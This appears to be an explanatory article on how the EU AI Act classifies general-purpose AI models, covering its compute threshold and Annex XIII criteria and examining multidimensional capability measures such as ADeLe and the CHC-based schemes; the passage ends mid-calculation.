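# Measuring General-Purpose AI Capability on Several Dimensions and Setting Regulatory Thresholds

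## General-purpose AI models, capability and the thresholds in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, which can do many different jobs and be built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2025, the providers of these models (roughly, the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market) have had to meet basic duties, including publishing a summary of the training content. The European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines on Chapter V that providers of the most advanced models have further duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it may pose, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

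A regulator therefore has to sort models into categories that the Act describes in words. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality" and "competently" performs a "wide range" of tasks. No instrument measures these qualities directly. A developer can count a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the arithmetic operations used in training, or the test questions the model answers correctly. Someone still has to argue that the count indicates generality or competence, and then choose the value at which the duties begin.

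Classifying a model under EU law involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the model is general-purpose. The second is whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which means roughly that it ranks with the best in existence. A modest language model can be general-purpose but far less capable than the best models, so evidence that settles one question may not help settle the other.

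### Whether a model is general-purpose

The Commission's online consolidated version of the Act is current to 27 July 2026. Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider markets the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 3 in July 2026, changing the definition of a safety component and adding definitions of company sizes, but it did not change point 63.

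Three recitals bear on the definition. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the relevant parts. Under Recital 97, the definition should rest on functional characteristics, in particular generality and the ability to perform many tasks competently. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general and competent if it was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels) at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

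Recital 97 describes general-purpose models by what they can do, but Recital 98 uses size, and a large model may not be general. For example, a billion-parameter model of protein sequences might satisfy Recital 98 on a literal reading, though few people would call it general. The Commission's guidelines later used another measure of size, training compute, for the same purpose, with 10^23 operations as an indicative criterion.

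The definition's wording is also a problem for anyone who prefers to test what the model does. Burden and colleagues split the definition into four parts and work on only two, generality and competent performance. They treat the research exemption as purely legal and the potential for integration as partly a matter of access. They also point out that "wide range" has no meaning until someone decides what counts as a task. A model that only translates between fifty pairs of languages performs fifty tasks if each pair counts as one, but a single task if translation does. The definition also does not specify whether "competently" is measured against an average person, an expert or another model.

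### The terms of measurement

The Act defines an AI system but not an AI model. The model is the trained mathematical object, and the system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window, a web search tool, a calculator or a set of standing instructions. Chapter V places its duties on providers of models, but nobody can test a model with nothing around it. Burden and colleagues describe a language model without a user interface as an "inert matrix" because no one can give it instructions. A model with web search can also find information it would otherwise lack, and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. A test result therefore describes a model combined with a particular interface and tools, and Burden and colleagues suggest that policymakers may need to decide which ones a model gets before anyone tests it.

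Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. A model's performance on a benchmark is the share of items it gets right under the conditions of that run. Capability is an ability that an evaluator infers from performance and that should carry over to items the model has not yet seen. This inference is difficult because equal scores can be evidence of quite different capabilities, as when one model scores 80% on easy items and another scores 80% on hard ones. Burden and colleagues reject simple averages of accuracy across benchmarks partly for this reason, and partly because benchmarks differ in how often a random guess succeeds. They add that a ten-point gain over a baseline of 90% is a bigger achievement than the same gain over a baseline of 30%.

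Generality is a matter of breadth, so a model can be highly capable with almost no generality. A chess engine that beats every human player, for example, is not general-purpose. Less extreme cases are harder to classify. If one model scores 98 out of 100 in mathematics and 34 in each of three other fields, and another scores 50 in all four, both average 50. A regulator who sees only the average cannot tell the specialist from the all-rounder. Even with all eight scores, the regulator still needs a rule for deciding whether either model covers a "wide range" competently.

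That rule will contain a threshold, the value at which the legal consequence changes. Because scores and computation vary by degrees and legal categories don't, any threshold will put some models that hardly differ into different categories.

### High-impact capabilities and the routes to classification

Point 64 of Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most ...". Because this standard is relative, it rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model, and a model that meets it one year can fall short the next. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model has to match them in all respects or only some.

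The law singles these models out because of systemic risk. Point 65 defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

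The European Commission's *Article 51* contains two conditions, and either one suffices to classify a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk:

- Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities. The evaluation must rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", among them indicators and benchmarks. The article names no tool, no benchmark and no score.
- Under point (b), the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whose role, in the text of the Act from the Council of the European Union, is to support enforcement and in particular the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose AI models. (The AI Office is the Commission's own centre of expertise on AI.)

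Article 51(2) sets the article's only numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP (ten trillion trillion additions, multiplications and the like). According to *Recital 111*, training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force. Compute is also practical to use because a provider can estimate it from the training plan, whereas capabilities tend to become apparent later. The legislators acknowledged in the same recital that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

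*Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets condition (a) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it or of learning that the model will meet it. A company that has planned a training run above 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify before the run ends. Read literally, the duty also covers a model below that figure whose capabilities match the frontier, because condition (a) is about capability and the compute figure only creates a presumption. But the condition specifies no benchmark or score, so the provider of such a model has no clear way to know that it must notify. The Commission can still designate a model that it finds itself.

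A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model, although it meets the condition, exceptionally "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". If its arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands. On its face, Article 52 allows an argument about risk, not an argument that the model is weaker than its compute implies. But because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, poor results on good capability tests look like the most natural evidence for a provider to bring. This gives benchmarks a second use in the procedure, besides condition (a).

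When the Commission itself designates a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, the provider can request a reassessment. It must wait at least six months after the decision and give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before its next request. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

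Legislators expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement them with benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the main law empowers it to adopt. The drafting is a little odd, because the power covers "thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" but paragraph 1 lists no numerical threshold. The power is needed because a fixed number of operations covers more models as hardware gets cheaper, whereas the definition of high-impact capabilities is tied to the most advanced models of the day. In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission says any update would aim to keep singling out those models, and mentions a different value and additional thresholds as possibilities. The consolidated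 text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations.

Recital 111 also states that the thresholds, tools and benchmarks the Commission adopts should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". It is difficult to predict all three with one number. A measure could predict capability well but risk poorly, for instance if the danger depends on one specialised skill or on how many people use the model.

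### The criteria of Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission to use when designating general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The compliance firm Prighter reproduces points (a) to (d) in *Annex XIII*, its copy of the law. The Commission's questions and answers and Recital 111 describe what point (e) covers. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) quotes points (f) and (g).

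| Point | Criterion | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Number of parameters | Size of the model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens (the small units into which developers divide text) | Input to training |
| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or an indication of it from estimated cost, time or energy use | Input to training |
| (d) | Kinds of input and output, such as text | Design |
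| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, with autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability, and partly the surrounding system |
| (f) | Impact on the internal market through reach, with a presumption of high impact from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The law already contains a measure with several dimensions, but they differ in kind. Parameters, data and compute are inputs to a model. Only point (e) concerns what the resulting model can do. Points (f) and (g) concern the market, and would change if the provider cut its prices, even if the model stayed the same. The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no overall threshold, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". This lets the Commission deal with unusual models, but makes the outcome hard for a provider to predict. The Commission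 can amend the criteria by delegated act.

Röttger and colleagues consider risks that come from a model's reach, meaning those that exist only because many people use the same model. The main one they identify is bias. A chat assistant that slants its answers on a political topic has a small effect on each user, but across millions of users these effects may add up to a shift in public opinion, even if the model is far from the frontier. They judge such risks less severe than those of frontier capability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but almost certainly present already because these models are so widely used. They conclude that the Act permits the Commission to take reach into account. Recital 111 supports this view because it treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The definition in Article 3(65) is less helpful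 to their case because it makes systemic risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. A popular but mediocre chatbot has no such capabilities, so a designation based on reach alone would have to overcome that wording.

### Who wrote the main proposals

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science and knowledge service, has done much of the work on turning these provisions into measurements. After the EU institutions reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, the Centre began an internal study with two external experts. The resulting report, whose first author was José Hernández-Orallo, gave preliminary views on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. The Centre then assembled a pool of 15 external experts, who worked closely with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025.

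Their main product is a collection of six reports, which the Joint Research Centre announced on 14 October 2025. One is about training compute thresholds. Two are about general-purpose status. The first of these presents the framework by Burden and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, and the second presents a method for deciding when a modified model has become a new one. The other three are about systemic risk and cover high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach.

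The reports have no legal force. The editors say that the reports express their authors' opinions, not the position of the Commission or the editors, and that many of the problems still lack a widely accepted solution. The experts had some influence through their contributions to the Commission's 2025 guidelines during the public consultation, but they left the decisions with the most direct legal consequences to others. Burden and colleagues, for example, wanted a method that follows the legal definition, is easy to apply, is hard to manipulate and stays relevant for about two years, but they set no numerical threshold for it.

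## Which dimensions to measure: cognitive abilities, knowledge and features of the task

Nobody can test a model on every task that a "wide range" might include. Burden and colleagues therefore look for a short list of abilities that many tasks draw on, and treat competence across the list as evidence of generality. A model's results can reflect only weaknesses in the listed abilities, so the choice of dimensions can largely determine its classification before any testing.

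### From a theory of human intelligence to four domains

The starting point is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely accepted psychological model of how human mental abilities relate to one another. Psychologists built it using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding tests on which the same people tend to do well, and attributed the overlap to shared abilities. The version that Burden and colleagues use has a general factor called g at the top, ten broad abilities in the middle and over 70 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (roughly, solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (roughly, what a person has learned), short-term memory and processing speed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests moved towards this model in the late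 1990s and 2000s.

Even for humans, the list of cognitive abilities isn't settled. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Burden and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think the theory relies too heavily on factor analysis. Rival theories by Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg try to capture qualities the theory may miss, such as creativity, practical problem solving and emotional intelligence.

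Burden and colleagues take their next list, of 14 abilities, from Tolan and colleagues (2021). Researchers had designed the list to apply to both people and machines. They based it on their reading in human psychology, animal cognition and AI, rather than on a factor analysis of AI systems' scores. Tolan and colleagues took tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks, and used the list to mark which abilities each task needs.

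The next step was ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced. It consists of 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, with a grade for how much each item requires of every dimension. ADeLe's first version contains only text, and it uses half of the 14 abilities:

- It keeps attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking); mind modelling and social interaction; and navigation, which becomes spatial reasoning.
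- It drops memory processes; sensorimotor interaction; visual processing; auditory processing; planning and sequential decision-making; communication; and emotion and self-control.

Zhou and colleagues then split three of the seven abilities into narrower scales, which gives 11 ability scales. They added five fields of knowledge and two features of the task, for a total of 18 demand scales. A nineteenth dimension, unguessability, measures how likely a blind guess is to fail. The table lists all 19 and marks those within the four domains of the Joint Research Centre report.

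| Kind | Scale | What it grades | In the four domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Attention and scan | Finding or focusing on particular elements | Yes |
| Ability | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text or other meaningful content | Yes |
| Ability | Verbal expression | Producing and articulating ideas | Yes |
| Ability | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming concepts, generalising from examples, drawing analogies | Yes |
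| Ability | Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises and deriving conclusions | Yes |
| Ability | Quantitative reasoning | Working with quantities and numerical relationships | Yes |
| Ability | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task | No |
| Ability | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and regulating one's own reasoning | No |
| Ability | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Judging what one does and doesn't know | No |
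| Ability | Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about other agents' beliefs, aims and emotions | No |
| Ability | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding positions and physical interactions | No |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, business, engineering and similar fields | No |
| Knowledge | Customary everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life | No |
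| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics | No |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields | No |
| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature and similar fields | No |
| Task feature | Atypicality | How unlikely the item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests | No |
| Task feature | Volume | How long a competent person would need | No |
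| Task feature | Unguessability | The chance that a guess fails | No |

Burden and colleagues cut the list to four domains, which correspond to six of ADeLe's scales, mainly to save developers and other testers work. They describe the four as a minimum that a general-purpose model needs, and concede that "a different selection may be defensible". Such a model can do without sensorimotor interaction, for example, they argue, because many demanding tasks involve no physical contact with the world. In discussing the selection, they give no comparable reason for leaving out metacognition or planning.

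The lack of a planning scale is a weakness. Burden and colleagues admit their four domains mostly cover taking in, analysing and producing information, whereas the legal definition also implies acting to achieve a goal. They rely on the benchmark tasks to cover action. But ADeLe's items come largely from question-and-answer tests, and Zhou and colleagues expect that a version for agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could need more dimensions.

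### Three kinds of dimension

One puzzle has four premises: every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The solver has to work out how A and E are related. On ADeLe's scales, which run from 0 to "5 or more", Zhou and colleagues suggest grading the puzzle 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. It requires no facts about the world, so it tests an ability. A well-known psychological test, in which Sally looks for a marble that someone moved while she was away, tests a different ability. That test could get 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

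Four of the five knowledge scales follow the stages of formal education, from primary school to graduate study. A question that requires the ideal gas law, for example, is graded 3 in natural sciences because students typically learn the law in high school. Annotators are supposed to ignore how much reasoning the question needs. The fifth scale covers everyday knowledge, which has no school curriculum, so it runs from what everyone in a society knows to familiarity with the customs of many cultures. The full grading rules are in the supplement to the later *Nature* version of Zhou and colleagues' paper.

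Features of the task can make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. One such feature is volume. If an exercise has ten simple additions and a model must get all ten right to get the mark, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get the mark only about 60% of the time. Guessing has the opposite effect, since a model that knows nothing can still score about 25% on questions with four options. Familiarity also matters, because a model may have memorised the answer to "What is 2 + 2?" but is unlikely to have memorised the sum of two arbitrary 16-digit numbers.

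Zhou and colleagues measured how much these features matter by training a separate predictor for each model to predict from an item's grades whether the model will answer correctly. They reported its accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a predictor using all 19 dimensions reached 0.881, one using only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached 0.809, and one using the other 16 reached 0.871. The accuracy of the three-feature predictor suggests that a good part of an ordinary benchmark score reflects question design, though less than the 0.809 implies, because atypicality and volume tend to rise with the ability demands.

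A regulator has good reason to record these task features but less reason to give a model credit for them. Volume may be an exception. ADeLe's volume scale goes up to tasks that would take a competent person more than 16 hours, such as auditing a year of a company's accounts. A customer would probably consider it a capability to do that much work without accumulating errors. Zhou and colleagues classify volume as extraneous, but they also count it among the 18 demands and give each model an ability score for it.

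### Cases on the boundary

A single correct proof doesn't show whether a model recalled it or worked it out. Grading the item's demands doesn't fully solve this problem, because those demands depend on how the solver approaches the item. In ADeLe, recalling known information counts as 0 on the conceptualisation scale even for complex tasks, so an annotator could grade a famous proof low as something to recall or high as something to construct. The rubric for spatial reasoning addresses this explicitly by having annotators consider the minimum way of solving the task.

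Comparing a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar items that need the same level of reasoning helps separate reasoning from memory. If the model does well only on the familiar items, memory is the more likely explanation. The atypicality scale exists to allow this comparison, but its annotators judge how common an item is in general, which may differ from how often it appears in a particular model's training data. The rubric also rules out the top grade for anything found in standard tests or benchmarks, and ADeLe takes all its items from existing benchmarks, so it should contain no fully novel tasks. Success on such tasks is the best evidence that a model can derive a proof it has never seen.

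Web search makes it harder to measure knowledge separately from cognitive abilities. A model with search can answer a question about an obscure reaction without already knowing the answer. It has to write a sensible query, find the relevant passage and recognise that the passage answers the question, which requires attention, comprehension and the ability to identify relevant information. A knowledge score obtained with search therefore partly measures the search tool. Search affects reasoning scores less, unless it turns up a worked solution.

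The third case is a model that reasons well but knows no chemistry. Ideally it would score high on logic and low on natural sciences. ADeLe comes close because it calculates each ability score only from items on which no other demand is higher. But ties are allowed, so an item rated 4 for both logic and natural sciences still counts towards the logic score, and the model's ignorance of chemistry would lower that score somewhat.

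### Whether knowledge belongs in a test of generality

Burden and colleagues say they selected "cognitive and knowledge capabilities", but none of their four domains is a field of knowledge, and they don't explain why. The closest domain is conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, whose definition mentions accumulating knowledge. But this refers to learning new things and covers little of what the model already knows.

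There is a decent case for leaving out knowledge. The Act's definition is about models that others can integrate into their own products, and a company that does this can supply missing knowledge by connecting the model to a database or including documents in the prompt. Better reasoning is much harder to add this way. Zhou and colleagues also found, across 15 language models, that knowledge scores depend mostly on model size, while reasoning and abstraction gain more from chain-of-thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. A knowledge requirement would partly duplicate the parameter count in Recital 98, which is a poor guide to generality.

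Knowledge scales can also be parochial, because school curricula and everyday knowledge differ between countries. Zhou and colleagues accept that all such taxonomies are "culture-laden". An EU regulator would have to decide whose everyday knowledge counts in a market of 27 countries.

The wording of the law, however, supports measuring knowledge, because it requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks competently. A model that knew no law, medicine or history would fail many of them, no matter how well it reasoned. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory also treats acquired knowledge as a broad ability, so anyone who draws on the theory but leaves knowledge out should explain why. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, knowledge of formal sciences was among the six dimensions that contributed most to predicting whether models would succeed.

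Two published results suggest how much the omission could matter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on the output of a much larger reasoning model. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B has more than fifty times as many parameters. Burden and colleagues calculate nearly equal averages over the four domains, 3.68 for the small model and 3.73 for the large one. But Zhou and colleagues report that the small model answered 55.5% of all ADeLe items correctly and the large one 68.3%. Knowledge probably explains part of this gap, since the large model's size should help it most there, although the overall scores reflect every kind of demand.

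Much of the disagreement is over whether the Act refers to what a model can do as supplied or what it could do with the right documents. "Displays significant generality" suggests the first reading, and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems" suggests the second. Even if knowledge isn't scored, the test still requires it, because nearly all real questions presuppose some facts.

Requiring a low minimum score in each of several fields, tested without web search, seems closest to the wording of the definition. "Wide range" refers to breadth, and a model that reasons well only about chemistry would miss the minimum in other fields. Graduate-level depth in one field matters more for systemic risk, for instance when the field is relevant to weapons.

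### What other schemes include

Hendrycks and colleagues started from the same theory but arrived at a very different list. They wanted to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its abilities. They left out physical skills such as movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. The list has ten components, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI. In October 2025, they published the following scores for two OpenAI models.

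| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The components closest to the Joint Research Centre's four domains are reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning. On these three, GPT-5 scores 27 of 30 points, or 90%, compared with 57% on the full list. GPT-4 scores 33%, compared with 27% on the full list. The match is loose, because on-the-spot reasoning also covers planning and understanding other minds, and the Centre's attention and search domain has no clear counterpart. Still, GPT-5 would look nearly complete to a regulator who used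 only these three components, but would fail almost half the requirements on the full list.

Smaller decisions, such as whether to split one ability into two, affect the overall score less. The theory usually treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubles its weight. If the two memory scores were averaged into one and the nine resulting components had equal weight, GPT-5 would score about 61%.

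Hendrycks and colleagues also keep working memory and speed, which Zhou and colleagues consider "not very insightful" for AI systems. Each choice makes sense for its purpose. An inability to remember a film matters when testing whether an AI matches a human adult, but it is less obviously relevant to whether a model is general-purpose under EU law.

Vision and hearing are harder to handle in a legal test, because Recital 99 of the Act mentions models that produce images or audio as typical examples of general-purpose AI. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a text-only model loses at least the 20 points for visual and auditory processing. Burden and colleagues instead treat text, images and sound as test formats. They would test each model in a format it was built for and require competence in only one. This is fairer to a voice assistant that takes only spoken questions, but it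 works less well for an image generator, which would have to show logical reasoning through the images it produces.

Physical skills divide the schemes most sharply. The AI Capability Indicators that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2025 include them. So does *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws five domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, plus sensorimotor skill. Its measure of generality is

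G = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

A model with perfect cognitive scores but no body would reach only half the maximum, on the grounds that embodiment is central to human cognition. This may be true of human psychology, but the rule would suit the AI Act badly. The Act regulates software models, and its own typical examples could not score above half without a robot body.

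Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. The vendor Enterprise DNA lists them as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, plus two composites, problem-solving and social cognition. None is a field of knowledge, although memory could cover some of what a model knows. The list includes metacognition and social cognition, which the four domains lack. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the list together with a public competition to build the evaluations, so it isn't yet a finished test.

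### Whether human categories fit machines

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities tend to go together in people, and these abilities may not go together in language models. We expect someone who can do university mathematics to be able to add, but Zhou and colleagues point out that language models have solved extremely hard mathematical problems and still made mistakes in basic arithmetic.

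In the table of GPT scores, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories and full marks for mathematics. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs a person's general functioning, and proposes extending this principle to machines. But if a machine can have a severe deficit in one category without its performance in another suffering, its score in one category is weaker evidence about the others than a person's score would be.

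Burden and colleagues reply that they use the theory "primarily as an inspiration", and that applying it to AI requires a careful translation. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they force a human framework onto machines, since they were free to drop processing speed, and ADeLe has no scale for it. But it also means that the century of human test data supporting the theory doesn't support their list, which they put together by choosing from the theory and adding to it.

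*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of schemes that adapt human test batteries to AI. The theory behind these schemes has an independent origin, which gives them some stability. But people still have to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and treat different formats and forms of memory. An applied scheme is therefore less stable than the theory, and its designers should disclose these choices.

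A list of dimensions for measuring machines needs its own evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with two other ways of classifying test items. Miller and Tang's taxonomy marks whether an item involves any of six common uses of language models, such as summarising or reviewing. Bloom's taxonomy, from education, places each item at one of six levels, from recall to evaluation. Zhou and colleagues used one simple formula to predict success from the match between a model's abilities and an item's demands. The average AUROC was 0.757 with ADeLe's dimensions, 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy and 0.671 with Miller and Tang's.

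ADeLe had advantages in this comparison because it used 19 graded dimensions, against six yes-or-no categories and a single scale, and some of its dimensions record guessing and familiarity. Still, the result suggests that its categories reflect real properties of language models, even though they are named after human abilities. It doesn't show that the four domains Burden and colleagues kept are the right ones. Their list leaves out judging what one does and doesn't know, the dimension that contributed most to Zhou and colleagues' predictions.

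## From task demands to ability scores

ADeLe grades the demands of each test item before it scores any model. Zhou and colleagues then run a model on the graded items, and its ability score for a dimension is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Item response theory, the usual statistical approach, estimates an item's difficulty from which test-takers get it right, so its results can change when the group of test-takers changes. ADeLe's scores depend only on the items and the model being tested, so a new release doesn't change older models' scores.

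Nature published the peer-reviewed version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe* expands the acronym as "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels" but describes the same method.

### Grading the items

Each of the 18 demands has a written rubric that describes the dimension in general, describes each level and gives three example items per level. The levels run from 0 ("None") to 5+ ("Very high"), with "Very low", "Low", "Intermediate" and "High" in between.

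Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the items. Each prompt contained one rubric, one item, and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. Grading 16,108 items on 18 rubrics produced 289,944 grades. Human raters usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 items on one rubric, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole set.

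The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Each benchmark had to be hard enough that models at GPT-4's level scored below 75%, and its answers had to be objectively right or wrong. Multiple-choice questions had to have at least four options.

Sampling up to 500 items per task gave 21,996 items, and two rounds of cleaning removed over a quarter of them. In the first round, GPT-4o looked for items with a wrong recorded answer, a subjective question or ambiguous wording. A human reviewer checked 50 of the items flagged for wrong answers, agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not tell on the rest. In the second round, two language models compared GPT-4o's answers with the recorded ones, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the items on which the two models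 did not clearly agree. Cleaning removed a lot of noise, but the remaining items are probably more predictable than the questions people ask chatbots.

### Whether people would give the same grades

Five of the paper's authors graded a sample of 900 items, 50 for each dimension, with three people rating each item. If their grades differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise the majority grade stood. Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's grades with this consensus.

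They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the actual grades) / (variance if raters chose levels at random).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. Before their discussion, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for social sciences and humanities to 0.91 for several other dimensions. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied sciences. GPT-4o was therefore about as close to the consensus as the raters had been to one another.

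These figures sound more precise than they are, because random choice is an easy baseline to beat. Choosing at random among six levels gives a variance of about 2.9. An index of 0.86 leaves a variance of about 0.4, which means a typical gap of nearly one level between two grades. Agreement is also much worse on some items than the average suggests. In the grade comparisons in Zhou and colleagues' supplement, the humans put 13 everyday-knowledge items at level 3, and GPT-4o's grades for them covered every level from 0 to 5. Agreement on mind modelling looks better, but over half the sampled items got a 0 from both the humans and GPT-4o, and it's easy to agree that a question involves no other minds.

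Random grading errors have a limited effect on an ability score because they partly cancel out over hundreds of items. A consistent error is worse. If GPT-4o graded every logic item half a level too high, every model's logic score would also be about half a level too high. The models' ranking would stay the same, but some models could cross a fixed legal threshold that they should fall below.

### The filter

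Once the items have been graded, the tester runs the model on all of them and marks its answers. Zhou and colleagues used two language models to mark the answers, checked a sample of 100 marks by hand, and found that 98 were correct. For each dimension, the tester then calculates the model's success rate at every demand level.

Most items have several demands, which can distort these rates. In an invented example, 100 items require level 2 logic. Sixty of them have no other demand above level 2, and the model gets 90% of those right. The other 40 also require graduate-level chemistry, and the model gets 20% of those right. Its overall success rate at level 2 logic is 62%, so it looks weak at easy logic even though its main weakness is chemistry.

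The filter keeps an item only if none of its other demands is higher than the one being measured. This removes the 40 chemistry items from the logic results and brings the rate back to 90%. Those items can still count towards the model's chemistry results. For knowledge of natural sciences, the filter leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

A stricter filter would keep only items that place demands on a single dimension, but hardly any exist. Testing every combination of levels across 19 dimensions would take more than 600 trillion items. The filter is a sensible compromise, though it works unevenly. At level 1 it keeps only items that are easy on every dimension. At level 5 it removes nothing, because no grade is higher than 5. Since the filter keeps items whose other demands equal the logic demand, some of the decline in a model's logic results could come from those other demands rising at the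 same time.

This qualifies one of the main claims for the method, that an ability score does not depend on the mix of items. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the claim with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which gets 62% of the filtered natural science items right and has an ability score of 4.3. If the tester repeated the level 5 items 500 times, accuracy would fall below 40%, but the success rate at level 5 and the score would stay the same. This holds for exact copies, but new level 5 items with fewer other demands could have a different success rate and so change the score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the filter makes the results depend on how the dimensions correlate in the battery.

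### Reading off the score

The following success rates, for an imaginary model on one dimension after filtering, are invented.

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 95% | 85% | 65% | 40% | 15% |

The model crosses 50% somewhere between levels 3 and 4. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives

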